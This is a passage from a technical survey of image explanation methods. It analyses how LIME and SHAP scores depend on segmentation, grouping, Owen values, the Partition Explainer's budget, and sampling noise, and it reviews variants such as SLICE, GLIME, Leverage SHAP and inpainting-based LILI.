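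The surrogate model's intercept, β₀, is a more direct sign of interactions. For a linear classifier, the limit intercept equals the output on the fully hidden image, so it cannot be negative if the output is a probability. For a detector that responds only when p segments are all visible, the limit intercept is (1 − p)/2^p, which is negative when p is 2 or more. On a photograph to which InceptionV3 gave a 36% probability of "lion", Chaves obtained intercepts of −0.153 with the lime package and −0.150 with a separate implementation. The two runs used different random masks, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the negative sign. The network seems to depend on several segments of that photograph together, in which case cutting the lion more finely would lower the score of each piece.

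## Theory: how SHAP scores depend on the segments and their grouping

Unlike LIME scores, Shapley values add up to the classifier's output on the original image minus its output on the fully hidden image (the *baseline*), whatever the segmentation.

This total stays the same across segmentations only if the baseline does. Filling hidden segments with a fixed colour produces the same fully hidden image under every segmentation, but filling each segment with its mean colour produces a different one each time, sometimes so close to the original that the total is small. For Sokol and Flach's husky photograph, the Shapley values would add up to roughly 6 percentage points with mean-colour fill and roughly 74 with black. The examples below use a fixed colour.

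### Cutting a region changes its share

A fixed total does not determine each region's share. For example, a classifier might output 1 if regions A and B are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Whichever region is revealed last raises the output from 0 to 1. Each region comes last in half of the possible orders, so each scores 1/2.

Suppose B is split into B1 and B2, and the classifier needs both pieces. Each of the three segments comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3. A's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and B's two pieces together score 2/3, up from 1/2 for B as a whole, although the classifier, the image and the fill have not changed.

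The table compares the Shapley value of 1/p with LIME's 1/2^(p−1). In the last two columns, A is one segment and B consists of the other p − 1.

| Segments needed (p) | Shapley value of each | LIME score of each | B's total, Shapley | B's total, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

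The Shapley values shrink much more slowly than the LIME scores. But under either method all p segments score the same, so B's total is p − 1 times A's score, and a heatmap that scales its colours to the highest score would look identical for both methods.

This matters to anyone who adds up segment scores to see how much a whole object contributed. Suppose the classifier needs ten segments, nine on a lion and one on the grass. The lion's total is 0.9. If the segmentation instead leaves the lion whole and cuts the grass into nine necessary pieces, the lion's total is 0.1.

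A cut has this much effect only when the classifier needs both pieces. If B2 is irrelevant, cutting it off leaves A and B1 with 1/2 each and B2 with zero. If hiding B2 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, A and B1 get 0.48 each and B2 gets 0.03.

Shapley values do have two advantages over LIME. They depend less on how the classifier combines the segments. If it needs any k out of p interchangeable segments, each segment's Shapley value is 1/p, whatever k is. With five segments, that value is always 0.2, whereas the LIME score ranges from 0.06 to 0.375 depending on k. Kernel SHAP's masks also help with large objects, such as the earlier one whose 20 necessary segments LIME could not locate. With 72 segments, Kernel SHAP begins with the 144 masks that hide or show only one segment. Hiding any one of the 20 changes the output to 0, and hiding any other segment does not, so these masks are enough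 to locate the object.

Because the Shapley total is constant, splitting an object into more segments doesn't lower its total relative to unrelated objects. In the earlier example of a dog's face worth 0.5 and a ball worth 0.2, cutting the face into five segments reduces its LIME total to 0.16, less than the ball's score, but leaves its Shapley total at 0.5. However, a display that ranks single segments by Shapley score would still put the ball first once the face is cut into three or more segments, because each would score at most 0.17.

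### When does merging segments preserve a region's total?

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) prove a general rule that covers both columns of scores in the table. They write a classifier's output as a sum of effects, each belonging to a set of segments. An AND effect appears only when every segment in its set is visible, and an OR effect appears when at least one is. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the t segments in its set. The Banzhaf value, which LIME approximates, gives each of those segments 1/2^(t−1) of the effect.

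The rule also shows how merging changes Shapley values. Suppose an effect involves t pieces, of which k lie in region B, and merging combines the t pieces into g larger segments. B's total share of the effect then changes from k/t to 1/g. In the example with A, B1 and B2, it falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

The shares can differ only if the effect involves at least three pieces and more than one region. If a classifier responds to pieces only individually and in pairs, a region's total is therefore the same however the segmentation merges the pieces.

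Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, reach a similar result for Shapley values that measure how features contribute to a model's accuracy across a dataset. They subtract the sum of the members' values from the value of the merged group. Effects within the group and two-way effects between groups cancel, so any remainder comes from more complex effects between groups. They suggest using the remainder to measure these complex effects, but it can be zero even when such effects exist, because an effect that involves one member from each of three groups also cancels.

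Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) show in *groupShapley* that the two totals always match if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. The face-and-ball classifier satisfies the first condition, but Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that real models rarely satisfy both.

The independence condition is needed because their method estimates hidden features from visible ones. It is unnecessary when hidden regions are filled with a fixed colour, because that colour doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. It can matter with *inpainting*, which fills a hidden region using the pixels around it.

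Jullum and colleagues tested the conditions in simulations with ten features in three or five groups. With a linear model, the gap between the two totals grew as the features became more correlated, even without interactions. They also report a large gap for independent features when a model had nonlinear interactions between pairs of features in different groups. Two-way effects like these cancel in an exact calculation, so that gap probably comes from estimating each average from 1,000 random draws.

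None of these proofs shows which segmentation is correct. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features, and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. Zheng and colleagues propose judging a group by a number, Q, that is close to 1 when the classifier uses all the pieces of the group together. They tested it on networks trained to reproduce 20 artificial functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.95 for groups that a function always used as a whole and 0.01 for groups that it never used as a whole.

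Merging segments can change the scores of other segments even when Q is high. In the example with A, B1 and B2, the only effect involves both pieces of B, so Q for B is 1, yet merging B1 and B2 raises A's score from 1/3 to 1/2. The analysis by Zheng and colleagues does not capture this change because they define their own score for a merged group, which gives B 2/3 here instead of its Shapley value of 1/2. Calculating Q requires the classifier's output for every possible mask, which limits it to small numbers of segments. In their tests on sentences, they used ten words at a time.

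### The Owen value

One can group segments without merging them by using a method that the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. A segment's *Owen value* is its average contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively.

Put A in one group and B1 and B2 in another. Four orders keep the groups together:

- A, B1, B2
- A, B2, B1
- B1, B2, A
- B2, B1, A

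In each order, the last segment gets the credit. A comes last in two of the four orders and scores 1/2, while B1 and B2 each come last in one and score 1/4. The Owen value leaves out the two orders in which A appears between B1 and B2.

For a segment i in a group of t segments, with m groups in total, the formula is

Ωᵢ = Σ_H Σ_S [1 / (m · C(m−1, |H|))] · [1 / (t · C(t−1, |S|))] · [v(H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ S)].

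Here H runs over every combination of the other groups, and |H| is the number of groups in H. Each of these other groups is either completely visible or completely hidden. S runs over every combination of the other segments in i's own group. The formula is therefore one Shapley calculation inside another.

With A in its own group, its score is again 1/2, the same as before anyone cut B. This holds for any classifier: a group's total equals the Shapley value it would have as a single segment. Further cuts inside B therefore cannot change A's score or B's total. But the result now depends on the groups:

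| Groups | A | B1 | B2 | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {A}, {B1, B2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {A, B1}, {B2} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| {A, B2}, {B1} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A's score ranges from 1/4 to 1/2 even though every row uses the same three segments. The score now varies with how the segments are grouped rather than with how the image is cut.

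This is possible because the Owen value, unlike the Shapley value, guarantees equal scores for interchangeable segments only when they are in the same group, as Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. The classifier treats A, B1 and B2 the same way, yet the segment in a group of its own scores twice as much as each of the others. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method's usefulness depends critically on how the groups are defined.

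The grouping makes no difference if the classifier responds to segments only individually or in pairs, because the Owen value then equals the Shapley value. Linear models, which SHAP's documentation mentions, are the simplest case. If the classifier also responds to combinations of three or more segments, the user has to justify the groups. SHAP's *Exact explainer*, a guide to another part of the package, says the structure "could be chosen in many ways".

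### How the Partition Explainer divides an image

SHAP's Partition Explainer applies the Owen value to nested groups of pixels. It halves the image across its longer side, then halves each part across that part's longer side, and so on down to single pixels. The resulting hierarchy, called the *partition tree*, does not depend on the image's content. O-Shap and *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) replace the rectangles with regions that follow the colours and edges in the picture.

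The explainer begins with the outputs for the original image and the fully hidden one. SHAP offers blurring, inpainting or a fixed value as the fill. To split a region T into halves T1 and T2 while a set Q of other regions is visible, the explainer creates two more images. One shows Q and T1, and the other shows Q and T2. It can then measure the effect of T1 both with T2 hidden and with T2 visible, and it averages the two. For a pixel i in T1, Rashid and colleagues write this step as

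Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T2, T1) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T1).

The same rule applies to each term on the right when the explainer splits T1. If it splits a region no further, it divides the region's effect evenly among its pixels:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q)] / |T|,

where |T| is the number of pixels in T.

Suppose the first cut separates the lion from the background in the earlier two-segment example. The lion's score of 0.60 is the average of its gains with the background hidden (0.50) and visible (0.70). Splitting the lion's half again takes two calculations, one for each gain, that divide the gain between the two new parts. Each part's score is the average of its two shares.

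Each cut makes two groups, so if it separates pieces the classifier needs together, each group gets half of the credit, whatever its size. For example, suppose a detector needs every pixel of a shape, and the shape lies in the left half of the image except for a small tip. The left half and the right half each get 0.5. If the shape were shifted slightly so that all of it lay in the left half, the left half would get 1 and the right half 0. Real classifiers are less strict, but an object's position relative to the first few cuts can still affect its heatmap.

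### Which region does the explainer split next?

Splitting every region would take too much computation, so the explainer concentrates on those that seem important. Rashid and colleagues say it splits the region with the largest total score. The code in SHAP's *_partition.py* works slightly differently, because it queues a region with its neighbour hidden separately from the same region with its neighbour visible. It ranks each item in the queue by the absolute change in output multiplied by the item's weight in the average. It can therefore split a region in one context and leave it whole in another.

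This ranking can miss regions whose parts have opposite effects. If one half of a region raises the output by 0.3, the other half lowers it by 0.3, and the effects are additive, the region as a whole has no effect. It goes to the back of the queue, and the heatmap may show it as blank even though both halves affect the output.

Requesting several labels can also change the result for each of them, because the code ranks an item by its largest change across the requested labels. For example, the level of detail in the "lion" heatmap can depend on whether the user also asked about "tiger".

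The explainer draws no random masks. The only random element in the ranking is how it breaks ties between equally important items.

### Why the heatmap has blocks

A full expansion of the tree quickly becomes expensive. Each split needs two new images and produces four smaller problems, since each half needs a score with the other half hidden and with it visible. If a(d) is the number of images needed to expand the tree to depth d, then

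a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0,

which works out as a(d) = ⅔(4^d − 1). The cost roughly quadruples with each level, while the number of regions only doubles. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives:

| Depth | Regions | Size of each region (pixels) | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 112 × 224 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 112 × 112 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 × 112 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 56 × 56 | 170 |
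| 5 | 32 | 28 × 56 | 682 |
| 8 | 256 | 14 × 14 | 43,690 |

By default, the code uses at most 500 images, including the original and the fully hidden one. This is enough for four complete levels, or 16 regions, and part of the fifth. Dividing the whole image into single pixels would take around two billion images.

Concentrating on one spot allows only slightly more detail. A region at depth k appears in 2^k contexts, because each larger region around it has a neighbour that can be hidden or visible. Following a single branch down to one 14 by 14 square, in all its contexts, takes 510 images, which exceeds the default budget even without refinement anywhere else.

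When the budget runs out, the explainer spreads each remaining score evenly over the region's pixels, which produces rectangular blocks. SHAP's *Partition explainer* justifies this for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a connected chunk of the input. However, a block's whole effect could come from a small part of it, such as an eye in one corner, even though the block has a uniform colour. The partition tree and the budget also determine the block's borders, so the borders do not trace anything the classifier has detected.

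The SHAP tutorial *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* recommends 300 to 500 evaluations for enough detail. Its first example uses 100, which covers three complete levels and part of the fourth. From the resulting heatmap, it concludes that a bump over a bird's neck made the network choose "American egret" over crane, heron or flamingo. The heatmap may well highlight the right area, but so few evaluations give weak support for such a specific claim. The tutorial then repeats the explanation with 5,000 evaluations and changes the fill from inpainting to blurring, so any difference between the two heatmaps could come from either change.

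### The cost of exact values

With few enough segments, the scores can be computed exactly, without stopping early or sampling. Exact Shapley values for K segments require running the classifier on all 2^K masks. Exact Owen values on a balanced tree require far fewer runs, because other groups are only shown or masked as wholes, so the number of runs grows with the square of K.

| Segments | Images for exact Shapley values | Images for exact Owen values, balanced tree |
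|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 76 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 156 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,836 |
| 72 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 3,756 |

At 1,000 images per second, evaluating every combination of 10 segments takes about a second, and every combination of 50 takes more than 35,000 years. SHAP's documentation recommends its exact method for Shapley values with fewer than about 15 features, or Owen values with fewer than about 100.

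Merging segments before the calculation is another way to make it feasible. Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 features to 5 groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. For an image, the heatmap would then have only five regions, each with a single score.

Calculating Shapley values exactly removes the noise from sampling masks, but the values still depend on how the image is segmented. A's exact Shapley value is 1/2 when B is one segment and 1/3 when B is split into two segments that are both necessary.

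## Repeated runs: how much of a heatmap is sampling noise

A repeated-run experiment explains the same image more than once with the same classifier, segmentation and fill, but draws new random masks for each run. Any difference between the heatmaps is therefore sampling noise. Two ordinary LIME runs already meet these conditions in current versions of the software, because quickshift returns the same segments each time.

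Using more altered images reduces the noise, but halving it takes about four times as many. *BayLIME* (2020), which introduces a variant of LIME that uses prior knowledge, notes that running the classifier takes up most of the computing time, so users who need quick explanations cannot simply use more images. Another variant, S-LIME, uses a statistical test to determine how many altered images are needed for a stable result, but Tan and colleagues note that this takes far more computing time.

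### Why more segments make it harder

LIME leaves each of K segments visible with probability 1/2, so the number of visible segments has mean K/2 and standard deviation √K/2. As K grows, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean, and the masks show more similar fractions of the image.

| Segments | Visible on average | Standard deviation | Share visible in about 95% of masks | Share visible in the fullest of 1,000 masks |
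|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 3.5 | 36–64% | about 73% |
| 100 | 50 | 5.0 | 40–60% | about 66% |
| 150 | 75 | 6.1 | 42–58% | about 63% |
| 200 | 100 | 7.1 | 43–57% | about 61% |

With 200 segments, almost every altered image hides about half of them. The chance that an altered image shows at least 90% of the segments is about 1 in 10³³, so the sample contains none of the images close to the original that LIME's weighting is meant to favour.

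The noise also grows with the number of segments. Suppose all n masks have equal weight and there is no ridge penalty. Let R² be the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that a linear model would explain if it were fitted to every possible mask. The standard formula for regression errors then gives, approximately,

signal / noise = (n/K − 1) · R² / (1 − R²),

where the signal is the average squared score and the noise is the variance of a score between runs. If most segments score near zero, this ratio also gives the correlation to expect between the scores from two runs. With 1,000 altered images, the expected correlations are:

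| Segments | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.2 | R² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A finer segmentation can move an explanation both down and to the right in this table, because it raises K and also lowers R² if it splits an object that the classifier recognizes only as a whole.

Suppose the shape detector from the theory of LIME needs eight of 72 segments to be visible. It responds to only about 4 of 1,000 altered images. All eight segments are visible in those four images, but each of the 64 irrelevant segments also has a 1 in 16 chance of being visible in all four. About four irrelevant segments will therefore look as important as the eight real ones, and they will be a different four in the next run. A detector that needs only five segments responds to about 31 altered images, and an irrelevant segment has practically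 no chance of being visible in all of them.

### Stratified sampling

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* studies this problem on photographs. Its main example is a picture that the classifier labels "hyena" with a probability of 99.46%. The study varied quickshift's max_dist setting to get 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments, and ran LIME ten times on each segmentation, with 1,000 altered images per run and mean-colour fill. With 50 segments, the average heatmap picked out a clear region. As the number of segments grew, the classifier's outputs on the altered images covered a narrower range, the scores shrank and the heatmap became less focused.

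The paper measures these changes with two numbers. *Range coverage* is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the outputs on the altered images, divided by the output on the original. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the segments' scores divided by their mean. A coefficient near zero means all segments have nearly the same score, so no segment stands out in the heatmap.

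The paper explains the narrow range by comparing LIME's sampling with the Shapley value. The chance that LIME draws a mask with s visible segments is proportional to C(K, s), the number of such masks, while the Shapley weight of a single mask is proportional to 1/C(K, s). LIME therefore samples most often from the sizes at which a single mask has the least Shapley weight. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets the probability of a whole size against the weight of one mask. The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. With 200 segments, about 96% of LIME's masks show between 86 and 114 segments, and those sizes receive about 14% of the Shapley weight.

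The proposed remedy is *stratified sampling*. For each mask, the algorithm first draws a number q between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, then shows each segment with probability q. Every number of visible segments from 0 to K becomes equally likely, so the sample includes nearly complete and nearly empty images. To avoid changing what LIME estimates, the algorithm multiplies the weight of a mask with s visible segments by

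(K + 1) · C(K, s) / 2^K.

The comparison of the two sampling schemes used 150 ImageNet photographs, again with ten runs at each of the four segment counts. With LIME's usual sampling, some photographs had low range coverage and nearly uniform scores, especially at 200 segments. Stratified sampling gave wider coverage, a higher coefficient of variation and, on average, a higher R². The two schemes gave similar heatmaps on photographs where the usual sampling already covered the range well. In the hyena picture, stratified sampling highlighted the same spot in all four segmentations.

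The correction factor makes it hard to tell whether these results are an improvement. It restores LIME's original target, so with enough samples both schemes would give the same scores. The wider coverage comes from images to which the correction then gives almost no weight. At 200 segments, for example, it multiplies the weight of a mask that shows 180 of them by about 2 × 10⁻³¹.

Such uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which a standard formula gives as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Leaving aside LIME's own distance weighting, 1,000 stratified masks are equivalent to about 246 equally weighted ones at 50 segments, 176 at 100, 144 at 150 and 125 at 200. At 200 segments, the noise in each score should therefore be at least 2.8 times as large as with ordinary sampling.

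Noise can raise both of the paper's measures of success. It makes scores differ more, which raises the coefficient of variation. It can also inflate R² if R² is computed on the same samples used to fit the model. With 200 segments, almost all of the weight lies on the roughly 210 masks that show between 79 and 121 segments, and a linear model with 201 coefficients can fit almost any outputs on 210 masks.

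The coefficient of variation can also rise because stratified sampling nearly removes the influence of the original photograph, which LIME includes once in every sample. Suppose the classifier returns 0.99 for the original and almost zero for the other 999 images. The original's mask is all ones, so it contains no information about differences between segments, and the regression gives every segment a score of about 0.003. This probably explains many of the nearly uniform heatmaps. Under stratified sampling, the correction factor for the original is (K + 1)/2^K, which is practically zero, so this common score disappears. The mean falls and the coefficient of variation rises, even if the scores contain no new information about location.

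The hyena heatmaps are better evidence that the method finds a real signal. Each is an average over ten runs, which cuts random noise by a factor of about three. Noise would also be unlikely to highlight the same spot in four different segmentations. However, ordinary LIME's ten-run averages might show the same spot once the common score is subtracted. The most direct test would be how well individual runs agree. The paper does not report this, although it used ten runs for every photograph.

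The low range of the outputs is also less of a problem than it seems. If a classifier's outputs were 100 times smaller, the scores and their noise would shrink equally, and the segments would keep the same ranking. The noise matters when the remaining variation comes from rare combinations of segments. Dropping the correction factor would give the nearly complete images substantial influence, but LIME would then estimate something closer to the Shapley value. The paper mentions this option but leaves it for future work.

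### Removing unstable segments and blurring the rest

Many LIME variants aim to make repeated runs agree, but few have been tested independently. Knab and colleagues found that code was unavailable for about half the work they surveyed, and that many papers compare their variant only with standard LIME.

SLICE (Stabilized LIME for Consistent Explanations), a LIME variant by Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), addresses segments whose scores are positive in one run and negative in the next. Other researchers have re-tested it.

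The first part removes these segments. It bootstraps one set of altered images, drawing 10,000 new samples from it with replacement. It fits a linear model to each sample and estimates how often each segment's score changes sign. It then drops segments with an unstable sign from the explanation and repeats the procedure with the remaining segments until no more drop out or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. At least one stable segment remained in 199 of the 200 combinations of image and classifier.

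The second part replaces the fill with a blur, trying several strengths and keeping the one with the highest adjusted R², a version of R² that penalises extra coefficients. According to the signal-to-noise formula above, a higher R² should make repeated runs agree more closely. A mild blur changes the image only slightly, and a classifier's response to slight changes is usually closer to linear. But the scores then measure how much the classifier depends on the fine detail in a segment rather than on the segment as a whole.

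Bora and colleagues tested the method on 50 photographs of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset and 50 of everyday objects from Pascal VOC, with two classifiers and 20 runs each. Their consistency score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines agreement on the signs with agreement on the ranking. At the chosen setting, whether two runs share the same top-ranked segment accounts for about 89% of the ranking part.

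The supplement to *SLICE* (2024) gives SLICE's median gain in this score over LIME and over versions of SLICE with only one of its two parts.

| Images and classifier | Gain over LIME | Gain over blur alone | Gain over removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Pets, ResNet50 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Pascal VOC, InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Pascal VOC, ResNet50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

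Most of SLICE's gain in consistency comes from blur. With ResNet50, removing segments adds almost nothing to that gain. The comparison uses a reimplementation of LIME that paints hidden segments black, so it does not show how much SLICE improves on LIME with its default mean-colour fill. SLICE is also slower, taking 89 seconds on average to produce an explanation of InceptionV3, compared with 19 for LIME.

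Bora and colleagues also claim that SLICE describes the classifier more accurately than LIME does. SLICE beat LIME on most images in insertion and deletion tests, but usually by small margins, with a median difference in the area under the curve of between 0.002 and 0.01. In the insertion test, LIME did better on 7 to 14 of the 50 images, depending on the dataset and classifier. Bora and colleagues also measured the average change in output as segments disappear or reappear, using blur to hide them. That test favours SLICE, because SLICE also computes its scores with blur and LIME does not.

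In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* (2025), Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues repeated the SLICE experiments and added a third dataset, MS COCO. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME, but disputed the claim about accuracy because LIME's highlighted regions often overlapped more with the outline of the labelled object. This counts against SLICE only to the extent that the classifier uses the object, since the heatmap for a classifier that relies on the background should highlight the background. They also proposed GRID-LIME, which replaces the usual segments with a grid, and reported that it improves stability while remaining computationally efficient.

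### Sampling closer to the original image

Tan and colleagues tested two versions of GLIME. GLIME-Binomial uses the fuller, equally weighted masks described earlier, and GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the image instead of hiding segments.

An experiment comparing LIME with GLIME used one photograph from each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. It ran each method with ten random seeds and measured the Jaccard overlap between the top 20 segments. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's overlap was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 altered images, while both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400. LIME became more stable at larger kernel widths. At small widths, giving all masks equal weight also made it more stable.

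The first of these figures probably overstates how unstable the lime package is, because Tan and colleagues' formula makes nearly every weight negligible at a width of 0.25 and the package's formula does not. They also found an R² near zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, as one would expect if the ridge penalty had outweighed the data.

The same formula raises a question about GLIME-Binomial's stability. It keeps each segment visible with probability

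1 / (1 + e^(−1/ν²)),

where ν is the kernel width. At ν = 0.25, the chance of hiding a segment is about 1 in 9 million. For an image with 72 segments, there is then a 99.7% chance that 400 masks hide nothing at all. The classifier would receive 400 copies of the original, and every run would return the same uninformative scores. If the experiments used the formula as published, near-perfect agreement at this width is no evidence of a good explanation. At a width of 1, GLIME-Binomial hides about 27% of the segments, so comparisons at larger widths are more informative. There too, it needed fewer samples than LIME for the same stability.

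Tan and colleagues also showed GLIME and LIME explanations to two groups of ten people, who rated them from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, GLIME scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96 on how well the explanations matched participants' intuition. For wrong predictions, GLIME scored 3.42 and LIME 2.33 on how well the explanations helped participants understand the error. These ratings measure how convincing people found the heatmaps, and a convincing heatmap may not reflect how the classifier works.

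### Sampling noise in Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also estimates its scores from a sample of masks, but researchers can often measure its error by comparing the estimates with exact Shapley values. A fast algorithm calculates these values for classifiers built from decision trees, even with many features. For any classifier with few features, a computer can calculate them by trying every mask. This comparison is more informative than checking whether runs agree, because it also reveals errors that the runs share.

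Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed how Kernel SHAP draws its masks. A *leverage score* measures how much one data point can influence a regression. They proved that in Kernel SHAP's regression the leverage score of a mask with s of K segments visible is 1/C(K, s). Sampling in proportion to these scores means drawing a size between 1 and K − 1 with equal probability, then drawing a random mask of that size. Kernel SHAP's usual probabilities give more weight to the smallest and largest sizes.

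The Leverage SHAP paper compared its method with two versions of Kernel SHAP on eight tabular datasets, using exact Shapley values as the reference. One was a basic version. The other, the optimised version in the shap package, never draws the same mask twice and draws each mask together with its complement, which shows exactly the segments the first one hides. Leverage SHAP uses the same two refinements, and its squared error was on average about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the number of samples, so this is about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples.

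The Communities dataset had the largest errors. With ten model evaluations per feature, the average squared error, divided by the sum of the squared exact scores, was 0.118 for the basic version, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Taking square roots gives errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the overall size of the scores. With errors of this size, the largest scores would be fairly reliable, but many small ones could have the wrong sign.

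Leverage SHAP also has a more useful theoretical guarantee than LIME, whose proofs require extremely large samples. For a given accuracy, the number of evaluations Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of segments. However, its guaranteed error also depends on how well a linear model fits the classifier's outputs, as LIME's noise does. In experiments, all the regression-based methods had larger errors when this fit was worse.

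Most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP comes from drawing masks in complementary pairs. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that pairing reduces the variance of the estimates.

Sampling each mask together with its complement removes the noise from effects that need two segments. Suppose two segments add 1 to the output only when both are visible. Subtracting the complement's output from the mask's output gives 1 if the mask shows both segments, −1 if it hides both and 0 if it shows only one. A linear model reproduces these three values exactly if it gives each segment half of the effect, which is also its Shapley share. Effects that need three segments still cause noise, because no linear model reproduces their differences exactly.

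Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved a more general result in *PolySHAP*. Their method adds terms for combinations of segments to Kernel SHAP's linear model, then divides each term equally among the segments in it. With paired masks, adding a term for every combination of two segments gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as the plain linear model, whatever the classifier. Pairing the masks therefore already accounts for every two-way effect, without fitting extra coefficients.

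Improving on paired Kernel SHAP requires fitting a model that includes combinations of three features. Fumagalli and colleagues found that these reduced the error further when there were few features. But 14 segments have 364 combinations of three, while 72 segments have 59,640, far too many to fit with a normal sampling budget. With 60 or more features, their method could include only some of the combinations, and the improvement was smaller.

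It is hard to say how noisy Kernel SHAP is on an ordinary photograph, because Musco and Witter tested no images, and Fumagalli and colleagues tested image classifiers with only 9 to 16 segments. They used so few so that they could calculate the exact values, which is infeasible with the 50 to 200 segments common in LIME.

### How the fill affects agreement between runs

The fill affects the noise as well as the average score. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested this in *Inpainting Insights* by using a second neural network to inpaint segments. They were motivated by a photograph of a band-aid, on which they tried eight simple fills, including black, the segment's mean colour and the average colour of its neighbours. The band-aid itself did not have the highest score in any of the eight heatmaps.

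An earlier method, LIME-G, used inpainting with a network called DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues replaced DeepFill with a newer network, LaMa, and call the result LILI. They also expanded the hidden area by a few pixels, because quickshift often leaves a thin rim of an object outside its segment. In one photograph of rose hips, the rim was enough for LaMa to paint the fruit back in. Hiding the segment then changed very little, so LIME would have underestimated the segment's importance. When they expanded the hidden area, LaMa painted background instead.

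The stability test covered InceptionV3's top label on 100 ImageNet photographs, each explained ten times with the same segmentation. *Kendall's W* measures agreement between the runs. It is 1 when all runs rank the segments in the same order and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The calculation used the ten segments with the largest average scores, ignoring sign. The third column below converts W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs.

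| Method | Kendall's W | Average Spearman correlation | Standard deviation of W across photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colour | 0.889 | 0.88 | 0.080 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.84 | 0.109 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.69 | 0.184 |

LIME with its default settings is therefore fairly consistent about the order of its most important segments, much more so than GLIME's experiments suggest. The two studies used different measures, which may explain part of the gap. Kendall's W covers only the chosen ten segments, while the Jaccard overlap of the top 20 includes many low-scoring segments that can easily change places. As *BayLIME* points out, Kendall's W also does not reflect changes in the size of the scores if their order stays the same.

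The more realistic fill did not make the explanations more consistent. Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons. A segment hidden with a fixed colour always looks the same, but an inpainting network fills it using the surrounding picture, so its content depends on which other segments are hidden. Expanded areas also overlap, so hiding one segment removes part of its neighbours. Both effects create extra interactions between segments, which make the output harder to predict with a linear model and so increase the noise.

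Greater realism may still improve explanations on average. Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to real and altered images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. The distance was 6.7 for LILI's altered images, 30.5 for LIME's and 56.5 for LIME-G's. By this measure, LIME-G's DeepFill content was less realistic than LIME's flat patches of colour.

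The measure of explanation quality crops the photograph to the highlighted region and runs the classifier on the crop. The score is lower, and so better, when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. LILI averaged −1.82 with its best setting, LIME-G −1.74 and LIME −1.63. The difference between LILI and LIME is equivalent to the classifier's probability being about 21% higher for a crop of the same size. This gain is small compared with the variation between photographs, and LILI's best setting was picked from four using the same 100 photographs. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME.

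Flat patches can also push the output in the same direction in every run. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may respond to the patches themselves, for example by classifying a pattern of grey shapes as another object. Researchers call this *missingness bias*. A convolutional network such as InceptionV3 has to process a patch like any other part of the picture. A vision transformer divides the picture into small squares and processes them as a list, so it can leave out the hidden ones. LIME does not use this option because it changes only the picture, and leaving out squares would work exactly only if the segments followed the squares' borders.

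### Errors that every run shares

Averaging over many runs reduces the noise from random masks but not errors that occur in every run, such as missingness bias. Another such error arises with Sokol and Flach's photograph of a husky, where the mean-colour fill left the dog recognisable whichever masks LIME drew. Repeated runs would consistently give the hidden segments little importance.

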